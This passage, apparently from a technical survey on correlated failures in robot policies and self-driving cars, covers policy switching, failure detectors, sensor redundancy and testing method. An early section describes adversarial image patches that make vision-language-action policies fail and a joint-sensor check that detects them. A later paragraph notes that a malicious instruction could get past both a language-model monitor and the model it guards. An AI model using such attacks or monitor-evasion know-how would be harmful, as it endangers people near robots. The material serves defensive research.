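
For a buyer worried about patches, the vendor's name matters less than which backbone a policy came from and how much later training changed it. Pang and colleagues point out that keeping the backbone secret would make their attack harder. Secrecy would also keep a buyer from finding out that two vendors use the same backbone, unless the vendors told the buyer in confidence.

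Policies built on different backbones can also share a weakness. Wang, Xu and Li added the image of a second robot arm to the scene. OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 68% to 4%, and π0's from 92% to 45%. Under the bounds from the previous section, applied to each suite, the two policies fail together in at most 8% of episodes without the extra arm and at least 51% with it. Both policies need to find their own arm in the picture.

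To stop every robot in a mixed fleet, an attacker needs either one patch that works on every vendor's policy or a separate patch for each. If stopping some of the robots is enough, the attacker can pick the weakest policy, with more to choose from than in a fleet that runs only one.

### Checking the camera against the joints

A second policy that uses the same camera receives the same patched picture. Wang, Xu and Li based a defence on the fact that the sensors in the robot's joints do not depend on the camera.

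The defence calculates the arm's pose from the joint readings, then uses the arm's known shape and the camera's known position to work out where the arm should appear in the picture. It compares this location with where the policy's own visual features indicate an arm. The two normally match, but the patches that transfer tend to suppress the features of the real arm or produce arm-like features elsewhere. If the distance between the two locations exceeds a threshold, the defence masks the parts of the picture that contribute most to the mismatch, and the policy uses the rest.

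The researchers set the threshold without using attack examples. It flagged 98% of attacked frames for OpenVLA and 94% for π0, and wrongly flagged 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames, respectively. The next table shows success rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Success rate | OpenVLA, undefended | OpenVLA, defended | π0, undefended | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 68% | 68% | 92% | 92% |
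| patch from the 2025 method of Lu, Yu and colleagues | 0% | 63% | 76% | 92% |
| patch from the method of Fu and colleagues | 2% | 62% | 21% | 89% |
| image of a second arm | 4% | 60% | 45% | 83% |

When the second arm is in view, the defence reduces the share of episodes in which OpenVLA and π0 can fail together from at least 51% to at most 17%. Five image-only detectors had trouble with this attack, probably because a second arm looks natural. The best scored 0.78 for OpenVLA, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the joint check scored 0.97.

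On a real WidowX arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. The defence detected the patch in all 20 attacked attempts and raised the number of successes to 16.

The check can detect only attacks that disturb how the policy sees the arm. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that it could miss a patch that only hid the duck, although they expect such patches to transfer less well between tasks. The defence also needs access to the policy's internal features, which a vendor may not provide, and a camera whose position is known precisely. Turning the camera by a few degrees often produces the same mismatch, which is a useful warning that the camera has moved, but masking part of the picture won't correct the view.

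The researchers also tried patches designed with full knowledge of the check, and those that escaped detection did little more harm than noise. They tested this only on OpenVLA, on one suite and with variants of one older attack, so a better attack might still succeed.

Defenders can also benefit when policies share a backbone. Pang and colleagues suggest keeping one collection of test patches for each public backbone and using it on every policy built from that backbone. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), on image classifiers, aims to harden an encoder once so that the models built on it stay robust without separate work for each task. For this to work on robots, the robustness would have to survive the further training that turns a backbone into a policy.

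If the joint check raises an alarm and masking doesn't remove the mismatch, a backup that uses the same camera could fail in the same way. Stopping the arm would be safer wherever the task allows it.

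## Switching between robot policies to recover from failure

Stopping the arm keeps a failure from getting worse, but it doesn't finish the task. The comparisons so far mostly gave each policy a fresh start, so they don't show whether a second policy can take over partway through a task and finish it.

### Three policies on one arm

In *SWAP*, Das, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) let three policies from Physical Intelligence, π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, share control of a real Franka arm. After every action chunk, a small program called a router selects which policy supplies the next chunk.

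The router uses a critic, a network that estimates how well the task will go if a given policy acts next. It receives the camera image, the instruction and the name of the policy, but not the movement that the policy would make. To train it, the researchers recorded 10 successes and 10 failures for each policy on each task, 180 attempts in total. Training pushes the critic's score for policy k in scene o towards

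Q(o, k) = r + γV(o′),

where r is a reward paid only when the task succeeds, o′ is the scene after the chunk, V is the estimated value of that scene, and γ is a discount that favours faster routes. In this way a success at the end of an attempt raises the scores of the choices that led to it. The policies themselves stay unchanged.

| Successes in 10 trials | π0 | π0.5 | π0-FAST | Random switching | Learned switching |
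|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| marker into bowl | 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| cube into cup | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| cube from cloth into bowl | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| all 30 trials | 40% | 43% | 63% | 67% | 97% |

The router changed policy 8.7 times per attempt on average. In the attempt described in detail, it used π0-FAST to cross open space and π0.5 to grasp the marker. When the marker fell, the router chose π0.5 again, which picked the marker up. The router almost never chose π0.

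A policy working alone usually hovered after a mistake until time ran out. Even random switching did slightly better than the best single policy, perhaps because it soon passed control from a stuck policy to another. Das and colleagues didn't test whether interrupting and restarting one policy would help as much, so some of the gain may not need different policies.

### Choosing at the start or midway

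The 30 trials are too few to show whether the router could have reached 97% just by picking the right policy at the start of each trial. That strategy succeeds only when at least one policy can complete the whole task alone. If the three policies failed independently within each task, at least one would succeed in about 87% of trials, so even a perfect choice at the start would be expected to fall short of 97%. At those rates, though, 29 or more successes in 30 trials would still occur about 8% of the time. The policies might also have failed in different trials more often than chance predicts, which would raise the 87% figure.

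A further test with unfamiliar objects on the table gives stronger evidence. When the task was to move a cube from a plate to a bowl, π0 succeeded in 10% of trials, π0.5 in 30% and π0-FAST in none. Even if no two policies ever succeeded in the same trial, choosing the best one at the start of each trial could succeed in at most 40%. The router succeeded in 80%. With a marker instead of the cube, that limit was 90%, and the router matched it. Over both tasks, the router succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 35% for the best single policy and about 52% for a perfect choice at the start if the policies failed independently. Each single-task figure rests on only ten trials, but the 40-point gap on the cube task is hard to explain without switching midway.

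Suppose policy A completes 90% of grasps but only 50% of the carries that follow, while policy B completes 50% of grasps and 90% of carries. Each policy finishes the task 45% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one of them finishes in 70% of trials. Switching from A to B after the grasp succeeds in 81%.

The success rate of a switching system therefore doesn't measure how often its policies fail together. In the example, both policies fail in 30% of trials, yet switching fails in only 19%. Das and colleagues found that the policies have complementary strengths within a task, even though they come from one company. The arm didn't visibly jerk when control changed, because all three policies took the same camera images and used the same command format. Policies from different vendors might not hand over control as smoothly.

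### When the router picks the wrong policy

In simulation, Das and colleagues tested switching among a more varied group of policies, π0 and four versions of OpenVLA, on disturbed scenes from LIBERO-Plus. Random switching succeeded in 2.7% of attempts, because the policies moved in incompatible ways and undid each other's work. Learned switching reached 63%, well below the best single policy's 81%.

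The main cause was that the router kept choosing π0 on the disturbed scenes, where it was only the fourth best of the five policies, with a 54% success rate. π0 had been the best, at 81%, under the conditions the critic was trained on. Removing π0 raised the group's success rate to 71%. A router is also learned, so a change of lighting or camera can make it choose badly at the same time as it makes the policies fail.

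### Choosing between π0.5 and GR00T

*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies* (Park, 2026) combines policies from two developers, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. At each decision, each policy proposes eight action chunks, and a critic scores all 16 without any input identifying which policy produced them. Critics tend to overrate movements unlike those in their training data, so the system discards any chunk that scores far above the rest and executes the highest-scoring chunk that remains.

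The test covered 18 tasks in simulated kitchens, with 20 scenes each.

| Success rate | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 49.7% | 59.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 71.1% | 73.9% |
| both policies together | – | 75.8% |
| the better policy for each task | 76.1% | – |

Much of the gain over GR00T alone comes from the critic. Adding π0.5 to GR00T and the critic brought only seven more successes in 360 scenes, which could be chance. A buyer who assigned each task to the policy that did better on it would have done about as well, at 76.1%, although that figure is slightly inflated because it relies on knowing the results in advance.

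The average also hides large differences between tasks. The combination beat the better policy on eight tasks, matched it on three and did worse on seven.

| Success rate | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | Combined | Choices from π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn off the stove | 5% | 55% | 70% | 46% |
| open a drawer | 80% | 80% | 95% | 34% |
| close the toaster oven door | 20% | 95% | 70% | 54% |
| open a cabinet | 60% | 95% | 75% | 63% |
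| turn on the microwave | 15% | 55% | 40% | 65% |

The other four losses were smaller, at 5 or 10 percentage points. The tasks were setting up a coffee mug, turning on a tap, moving objects from a drawer to the counter, and moving objects from the sink to the counter.

On the stove task, π0.5 nearly always fails alone but seems to handle part of it well. On the oven door, choosing π0.5 for half of the decisions lowered a nearly perfect success rate. Combining the policies helped most where they were about equally good. On pick-and-place tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 70% of scenes and GR00T in 69%, and together they reached 80%. On opening and closing tasks, GR00T with the critic reached 84%, and adding π0.5 lowered this to 77%.

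If the two policies failed independently within each task, at least one would succeed in about 85% of scenes (calculated from Park's results for each task). The combination fell well short of that. Its success rate dropped to 68.1% with a critic trained by an older method, and also with 32 proposals instead of 16. Both results are worse than using GR00T alone, so adding a second policy can make a robot less reliable.

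### Why robots rarely vote

Both systems pick one policy's movement, whereas N-version programs take a majority vote. Two policies rarely propose exactly the same movement, so a vote usually means averaging. In the first section's example, averaging would send the arm into the bottle. *MARS Policy* (2026) describes the same problem in a single policy that learns to predict one movement from demonstrations that took different routes.

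*Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) compared averaging several candidate actions, weighted by their scores, with carrying out the highest-scoring one. Averaging consistently did worse, partly because some quantities don't average sensibly. For example, headings of 359° and 1° are almost identical, but their numerical average is 180°, which is the opposite direction.

But averaging isn't always harmful. In *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) averaged 16 samples from the same policy at each decision. The success rate stayed at about 97% for π0.5 on LIBERO and went from 41% to 43% for GR00T N1.7 on a harder benchmark. Samples from one policy probably tend to follow the same route. Samples from two vendors' policies are less likely to do so, and the experiment didn't test averaging them.

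*VOTE* (2025) uses a vote to choose which predictions to average. The robot compares its latest prediction for the current moment with those it made a few steps earlier, and averages only the larger group of similar ones to avoid mixing two routes. But all the predictions come from one policy, so they can share its mistakes.

Voting among robot policies raises a further problem because each movement changes the scene that every policy acts on next. When three programs vote on an input, by contrast, the result doesn't affect the next input. If the left-hand route wins one vote and the right-hand route wins the next, the arm may get nowhere, even though each decision was reasonable. Staying with one policy for longer avoids this, but the system then needs a way to detect when that policy is failing.

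### Noticing a failure in time

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured how long a failing attempt can still be saved. For each of 66 attempts in which OpenVLA-OFT failed on LIBERO-Plus, they restored the simulation to its saved state at every eighth step and retried several times from each. They counted a state as recoverable if they estimated at least a 50% chance of success from it.

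In only 14 of the 66 attempts was there a state from which the same policy could recover by continuing. In 33, the policy could recover after a scripted retreat, in which the arm paused, sometimes let go of the object, and backed away. With either response allowed, 34 attempts were recoverable and the other 32 were not. In the attempts that the retreat could save, the last chance typically came at step 64 of 220, but a simple monitor that watches for lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

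The researchers didn't try a second policy, which might be able to take over later than the script could. But any backup could face the same timing problem. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Familiar Future*, raised the success rate after deliberately caused failures from 56% to 74%, but they timed the recovery to match the failure, and a robot at work would have to detect the right moment itself.

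False alarms cost something too. Suppose that an alarm stops the robot and someone resets the scene. Let p be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of those that the monitor catches, S the time saved by stopping one early, and C the cost of an unnecessary reset and repeat. The monitor breaks even when its false-alarm rate on good attempts is

f = p d S / ((1 − p) C).

OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of attempts. A monitor that caught every failure at the first step would save the time of about 0.23 resets per failure, and each false alarm would add the time of about 1.24 resets. Such a monitor would save time overall only if it raised false alarms in fewer than about 2.9% of successful attempts. The progress monitor caught 88% of failures, but late, which lowered its limit to 1.0%. Its actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so never intervening would have taken less time.

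False alarms are easier to tolerate when the response to them adds less overhead. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the scripted retreat instead of a reset, the overhead from alarms fell by a factor of 3 to 13, although no monitor clearly beat doing nothing with the two stronger policies. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) used a detector that reads the policy's internal signals. In 30,000 simulated attempts, only 29 failures came without an alarm, and the first alarm came on average within the first quarter of the time allowed. The paper notes that these results don't show how often the alarms were necessary. SWAP avoids alarms by reconsidering its choice after every chunk, but this means relying on its critic each time.

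### Detectors that share the policy's blind spots

A failure detector is effectively another version, and it can fail in the same situations as the policies it is used with. In the first section's example, policy B could recover from 70 of policy A's 100 failures. If a detector flags 80 of those 100 and its misses are independent of B's failures, the system recovers from 56. It recovers from 70 if the detector misses only failures that B couldn't have corrected, but from only 50 if B could have corrected every missed failure. The number of recoveries therefore depends on how much the detector's misses overlap with B's failures, as well as on the detector's overall accuracy.

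*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 failure detectors that, like VLAs, are based on vision-language models. Each detector received the instruction and the images from a finished attempt and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The 2,197 attempts came from 14 public collections. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models may do better. All five detectors specially trained to recognise failures scored below the general models they started from, though two only barely.

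The detectors did well when success depended on which object had moved, but much worse when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks such as fitting a peg, none scored above 0.60. They also tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. In one example, one camera appeared to show grapes in the gripper and two others showed them still on the table, but the detector reported success. Unstable grasps were among the most common failures of all four policies that Yu and Qiu tested, so detectors like these may be least accurate where they are most needed. FailBench doesn't test this directly, because it compares the detectors with each other and not with the policies.

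On average, the attempts that two detectors both got wrong made up 28% of those that at least one got wrong. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly fail on different attempts, but some overlap would occur even if their errors were independent. For the best two detectors, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, the overlap was 27%, compared with the roughly 14% that their accuracies imply under independence. Both were wrong on roughly 11% of attempts instead of the expected 6%, a dependence ratio of about 1.7.

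Detectors are easy to combine by vote because each one outputs only yes or no. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 0.82. Voting didn't help on contact-rich assembly, where it was most needed, and scored 0.55.

*SoK* (Gong, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of robot security, raises the same concern about attacks. If a language model guards a robot that another language model controls, one malicious instruction could get past both. The survey proposes asymmetric monitoring, in which developers build the monitor so that its failures don't coincide with the policy's. This is forced diversity applied to the monitor. The survey lists it as an open problem and doesn't test it.

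*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines two different kinds of monitor. A statistical test checks for action chunks that contradict earlier ones, and a vision-language model checks for lack of progress. A policy that stalls while sending consistent commands would pass the statistical test, but the vision-language model could still detect the stall.

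A system that detects a failure also needs a way to correct it. *ReCoVLA* (2026) trains a separate correction for each known type of failure and uses a vision-language model to choose among them. If the model doesn't recognise the type, the original policy continues without a correction.

A different sensor may be the most promising source of diversity for a monitor. Four of FailBench's collections recorded force or sound, which none of the detectors used. A force sensor in the wrist could detect that a peg had stopped short of its hole even when every camera-based model classified the peg as in place.

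## Redundancy in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars already combine sensors that work on different physical principles. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has made the strongest engineering claim that systems using different sensors fail independently. It developed one system that drives with cameras alone and another that uses radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and it multiplies their failure rates.

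### Multiplying two failure rates

In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, estimates that American drivers have one injury accident per 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robot taxis, each driving five hours a day, would drive 500,000 hours a day. If the cars were ten times safer than human drivers, the fleet would have an injury accident every day. If they were 1,000 times safer, it would have about one a quarter, which Shashua treats as the minimum standard. Perception could then cause no more than one accident in 50 million hours, and he considers it unwieldy even to collect that much test data.

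Shashua's solution is to build two complete systems. He compares them to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket. The probability that both crash at once is, in all likelihood, the product of their separate probabilities. According to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company ran two fleets of development cars, one without radar or lidar and the other without cameras. Each system builds its own model of everything around the car, whereas the more common approach, sensor fusion, builds a single model from all the sensors. Mobileye calculates the chance that the car misses a critical object by multiplying the chances that each subsystem misses it.

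If the two systems fail independently, they need far less testing. Each can fail once in about 7,100 hours, and both will still fail in the same hour only once in 50 million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that one system meets this rate takes about 21,000 hours without a failure, compared with 150 million hours for a single system that must meet the whole target. These calculations fit the claim in Mobileye's *True Redundancy* that tens of thousands of hours are enough instead of hundreds of millions.

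The argument doesn't need exact independence. In 2017 the company's engineers assumed only that

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails),

where c is an upper limit on the dependence ratio. But the size of c matters a great deal. Suppose all of each system's failures fall in the worst 1% of hours, perhaps during storms, and are independent within those hours. The dependence ratio is then 100, and both systems fail together once in 500,000 hours. That is ten times better than a human driver instead of 1,000 times, so Shashua's fleet would be back to an accident every day.

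### Primary, guardian and fallback

If either of two channels can make the car brake, an object goes unnoticed only when both miss it, but a false alarm from either one stops the car. A vote among three systems protects against both kinds of error. But as with robot arms, voting doesn't suit decisions with many possible answers, such as where the lane runs.

In the solution Mobileye presented in 2024, a primary system proposes a path, a guardian checks whether the path is valid, and a fallback system supplies another if the guardian rejects the first. In the company's braking example, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. For a yes-or-no decision, this arrangement gives the same result as a two-out-of-three vote.

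A theorem in Mobileye's slides gives the gain. If each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of order ε². The reason is that the combination can go wrong in only three ways:

- the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it
- the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too
- the primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong

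Each case requires two failures, so the total probability is at most 3ε², where ε is the probability that a single system fails, or 3cε² if dependence makes joint failures up to c times as likely. If ε is one in 1,000, independent systems would fail together at most three times in a million. If c were 100, the limit would be three in 10,000, still about a third of a single system's failure rate.

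*Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, from Driving Vision News, reports that in his 2025 talk Shashua assigned reproducible errors to a separate safety process and used the primary, guardian and fallback design against rare errors that engineers cannot easily predict or reproduce. A known weakness in fog, for example, should be fixed before anyone multiplies failure rates. This is a good answer to the storm example, provided that the engineers find the shared weaknesses first. Knight and Leveson suspected that testing instead removes the mistakes peculiar to one version and leaves the shared ones.

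BMW's Personal Pilot L3 uses a similar arrangement, switching to a safe fallback path when at least two sensor channels indicate a violated safety limit (*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, 2025). Mobileye uses redundancy to reduce the testing that each channel needs, but the framework still requires engineers to develop each channel to its original level of integrity.

### What the channels share

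Mobileye's engineers have physical reasons to expect a small c. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have trouble with bad weather but not with metal objects. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the engineers expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there. They add that the car will drive slowly when its lidar reports many false objects, which makes an emergency stop less dangerous. These reasons are plausible, but they don't give a value for c. Fog could also weaken a lidar's signal enough to hide a real car.

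Unusual objects could also cause camera and lidar systems to fail together. A lidar will usually register a mattress on the road as a surface, but software must still decide whether to brake for it. If that software learned from recorded drives, those drives may have included as few mattresses as the camera software's training data.

Some parts of the car have no second version. Mobileye says its safety method is built partly on a crowdsourced map and on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances. Both channels pass their models of the road through RSS. The company says RSS guarantees that the car will never cause an accident through its own decisions, but this guarantee depends on assumptions about how other road users behave. A wrong assumption would affect both channels, and so would a map that shows a closed lane as open, if both relied on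 it.

Bloomfield and colleagues advise against assuming that a vehicle's channels are independent and recommend measuring the correlation between them where possible. In one laboratory test of their experimental golf cart, the camera and the laser scanner failed on the same obstacle. The obstacle was in the camera's blind spot, which the scanner was supposed to cover, but the scanner either missed it or misjudged its distance. The room was cramped, so the result may not carry over to a road.

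Bloomfield and colleagues also found that retraining can create new failures. In an experiment on detecting network attacks, more training raised a neural network's accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, but the network now got 784 of 170,603 test cases wrong that it had previously got right. Similarly, if a camera network happened to work in situations where the lidar fails, an update could make it fail there too, even while improving its average score. Bloomfield and colleagues haven't tested this in a vehicle, but it is still a serious problem for Mobileye's claim that each subsystem's updates need only a small test of their own. Such a test would show the better average and miss the new shared failures.

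Contact between developers can also make failures less independent. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares several architectures, lists intertwined development of two models of the surroundings as a risk of one design. Mobileye's separate fleets reduce this risk, although Mobileye still runs both.

In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for cars that drive themselves without supervision in defined conditions, according to Mobileye (2026). The system is a set of procedures, so the recommendation does not measure how often the channels fail together.

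### A learned driver with a conventional check

Other designs avoid multiplying failure rates by making one part simple enough to verify. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a machine-learning layer does the driving and a verifiable safety layer protects against some of its failures. The guarantee assumes that the safety layer never produces a fault within the domain where engineers have verified it. The argument is similar to the one for Sizewell B's simple hard-wired backup, except that it treats the absence of faults as certain instead of probable.

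As a new feature, the safety layer may also use information from the learned layer. This could make the safety layer more capable, but it could also expose it to that layer's errors, which it is supposed to catch. The paper proves that the guarantee still holds if the information comes from functions independent of the one being protected. Lane detection qualifies, for instance, because the car has to detect lanes correctly to drive safely in any case. A lane-detection error can therefore still cause an accident, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

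*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) separates the primary and fallback paths more strictly. Several AI perception models vote in the primary path, while the fallback uses only simpler, non-AI algorithms.

A simple fallback can be safe mainly because the car hardly moves. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) tested a fallback layer that replaced a learned planner's path with one of 20 stock paths whenever the planner seemed too uncertain. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to as much as 99.7 out of 100, but the score for making progress fell from 86.5 to between 8 and 13. The fallback was crude, and a better one would probably lose less progress. Still, a car that keeps stopping isn't useful as a taxi, and stopping on a freeway creates other dangers.

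### Two planners with the same perception

A car can detect everything around it correctly and still choose a bad path. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested planning separately from perception. It used UniAD, a neural network that detects objects in camera images, forecasts their movements and plans a path. Look kept UniAD's perception and replaced its learned planner with textbook planners, which search for a clear path by explicit rules. The tests used 436 scenarios in a simulator that inserts extra cars into reconstructions of real drives.

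The best textbook planner scored 41.8 out of 100, and the learned planner scored 32.0. The learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. The textbook planner also hit a car in 131 of those runs (72%), completed the route in 31 (17%), and avoided the cars but didn't finish in the other 20. If the textbook planner hit cars in no more runs overall than the learned planner did, these counts give a dependence ratio between 1.7 and 2.4.

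The overlap in the planners' crashes depends on what the other car does. The learned planner hit a standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios and the textbook planner in 13. When another car steered towards them, both scored about 13. UniAD doesn't predict that such a car will turn, so both planners used the same wrong prediction. Look did not rerun the scenarios with perfect perception, so its results don't show how many of the 131 shared crashes came from bad perception and how many from bad planning. The textbook planner would be most useful as a backup for the ordinary mistake of driving into something the car has already detected.

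### Eight planners, scenario by scenario

*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025) partly fills that gap, because several of the eight planners it compares receive the exact position of every object. All eight ran on the same types of traffic scenario in the simulator CARLA. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the distance covered with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

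The table shows five of the planners. PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules. PlanT 2.0 and TF++ learned by imitation, CaRL learned by reinforcement, and Diffusion-Planner generates paths by refining noise. TF++ uses a camera and lidar, while the other four receive exact positions. The last row is calculated from the published scores for 16 of the 17 scenario types.

| Driving score | PDM-Lite | PlanT 2.0 | TF++ | CaRL | Diffusion-Planner |
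|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaving a parking bay | 100 | 100 | 85 | 52 | 1 |
| left turn at traffic lights | 92 | 88 | 93 | 18 | 90 |
| hazard at the side of the lane | 8 | 13 | 26 | 47 | 92 |
| construction site | 41 | 7 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| construction site on a two-way road | 18 | 9 | 27 | 7 | 7 |
| another car runs a red light | 33 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| correlation with PDM-Lite's scores | – | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

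The correlations are a rough substitute for the correlation between difficulty functions in the Littlewood–Miller model. They suggest that whether a planner is rule-based or learned is a poor guide to choosing a diverse pair. PDM-Lite and PlanT 2.0 have difficulty with nearly the same scenarios, although only PlanT 2.0 is learned. Its low-level controllers are adapted from PDM-Lite's, which may explain part of the similarity. CaRL is much less similar to PDM-Lite. Diffusion-Planner is the least similar, but it came from a different benchmark and ran on converted inputs, so the conversion may have caused some of its failures. None of the four correlations is negative, so these scores show no sign of the negative covariance that would make a pair fail together less often than independent planners would.

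Every planner struggled in scenarios with obstacles. The best average across the seven types was 36, compared with 79 for the best planner in traffic negotiation. Choosing the best planner for each type of obstacle in hindsight would have raised the average from 36 to 60, so the planners have different strengths. The exception is construction sites, where no planner scored above 41 on either kind. Three of the planners given exact positions did no better there than the rest, so a second set of sensors would not have solved the problem.

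In the red-light scenario, seven of the eight planners covered between 13.5% and 15% of the route, and four of them stopped at exactly 14.6% without committing any infraction. This shared failure looks suspicious. The planners may all have met the same difficulty there, or the scenario itself may have blocked the road.

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight autopilots, including four that use end-to-end neural networks. The car had to cross or join a road where another vehicle had priority, and the researchers varied the distances to the other vehicles. At intersections with yield signs, seven autopilots failed in 48% to 72% of cases, mostly by setting off without enough time to cross. The eighth failed from at least one starting position regardless of where the other vehicles were.

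The published failure rates don't show how often two autopilots fail in the same case. Transfuser failed in 71.5% of the yield-sign cases and InterFuser in 65.5%. If their test cases were identical, both must have failed in between 37% and 65.5% of them, and the expected figure would be 47% if they failed independently. At merges the autopilots differed far more, with comparable failures in 0.8% of cases for Apollo and 31.5% for LGSVL. A buyer who had tested only merges might choose Apollo as a backup and find that it fails in 55% of the yield-sign cases.

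All four end-to-end autopilots also failed some easy cases after passing harder ones of the same kind, but only one of the four conventional autopilots did. Such erratic failures might overlap less across autopilots than failures at the limit of what a car can do. They are also harder to find, because an autopilot that passes a difficult test may still fail an easier one.

Learned planners also do poorly at freeway exits. Sima and colleagues tested three established planners on 45 exit-ramp scenes. The planners scored between 36 and 44 out of 100, while the human drivers' recorded paths scored 95.

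### Waymo's cars in a freeway closure

A fleet that runs one company's software has no diversity between its cars. In November 2026 several of Waymo's driverless cars entered the same construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company says there were no collisions or injuries.

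The same cars have a very good average record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An injury rate measures how often cars have injury crashes per mile. It doesn't show whether their mistakes happen one at a time or all at once. The closure caused no injuries, so it would not have changed the rate, but the company still lost its freeway service in every city because of it.

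*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) argues that a low average failure rate is necessary but not sufficient. A developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable. Driving into a closed construction zone seems a fair example of an unreasonable risk, however rarely it happens.

More sensors might not have helped. The car that tried to get around the patrol cars had presumably detected them, so its mistake was probably in interpreting the scene or in planning. A different planner could in principle have stopped the car. But construction sites were among the hardest scenarios for all eight planners in CARLA, so it is risky to assume that another vendor's cars would have done better. Those planners are research systems, though, and Waymo's commercial rivals may be much more capable.

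A second vendor on the same freeway could not have rescued a Waymo car that was already in the closure, but at best it would have reduced the number of cars that entered. If half the cars had come from a vendor whose software recognised the closure, about half as many would have entered, but the number would have stayed the same if both vendors' software had the same weakness.

A second vendor would have made more difference afterwards. California's order applied to Waymo's cars and the company's pause to its own rides, so another company's cars could have kept driving on freeways. A city that relied equally on both companies would have lost about half of its driverless freeway rides instead of all of them. Waymo's cars also kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week, so limiting the suspension to freeways preserved much of the service even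 without a second vendor.

The Waymo closure involved one company, so we can't tell from it whether different vendors' failures are independent. An event that caught several vendors' cars at once would be better evidence of a common weakness, but documented cases are hard to find. Separate software would not protect a city against everything that vendors have in common. If none of their maps included a new road closure, cars from several companies could drive up to it on the same morning. A regulator who responded by barring all driverless cars from freeways would stop the whole mixed fleet.

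## How to measure failure correlation between learned controllers

Few robot and driving studies so far have run two policies on the same situations and published both sets of results. Average success rates only put bounds on how often two policies could fail together, and those bounds are often too wide to be useful. Measuring joint failures directly takes no special equipment, but it takes more trials and a stricter test plan than most robot studies use.

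### Defining failure and fixing the situations

Testers should write down what counts as a failure before any policy runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, also recommends that someone who did not write the criteria score the runs. The definition of failure should include the time limit, because two slow policies both fail under a short limit but may both succeed under a longer one. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of policies on a group of low-cost arms, set no fixed time limits and lists this as a weakness.

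Every policy then needs to face the same list of situations. The disturbance tests by Sawada and Kasahara are a good model. Before testing any policy, they drew ten random starting positions for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks and paired each position with fixed disturbance settings. They also checked whether each policy reached its published score on the undisturbed tasks, which guards against failures caused by a faulty installation. Five of the six came within 1.9 percentage points. The sixth, SmolVLA, did not, but its developers had released a version with less training than the one behind the published score.

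The mix of test scenes should resemble what the robots will encounter in use, because the dependence ratio changes with the share of hard scenes. Testers who deliberately add hard scenes need to know how often each kind of scene occurs in use so they can weight the results.

In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at several institutions choose their own scenes and compare two policies at a time without knowing which is which. This covers a far wider range of situations than a fixed list of scenes. But researchers can't test later policies in those same scenes, so they can't match the new failures with those of earlier policies.

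### Giving every policy the same start

In a simulator, giving two policies the same random seed doesn't guarantee that they face the same episode. *Faster and Better?* (2026) found that RoboTwin can give the same scene different instructions under one seed, and that the clutter on the table can depend on how many episodes the program has already run. In some RoboCasa tasks, when a saved success was reloaded, the checker marked it as a failure because the target positions were still those of another scene. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a published policy with the official seeds and got scores that differed by more than 27% on some tasks. Testers should therefore save the first camera image and the object positions of every episode and compare them across policies.

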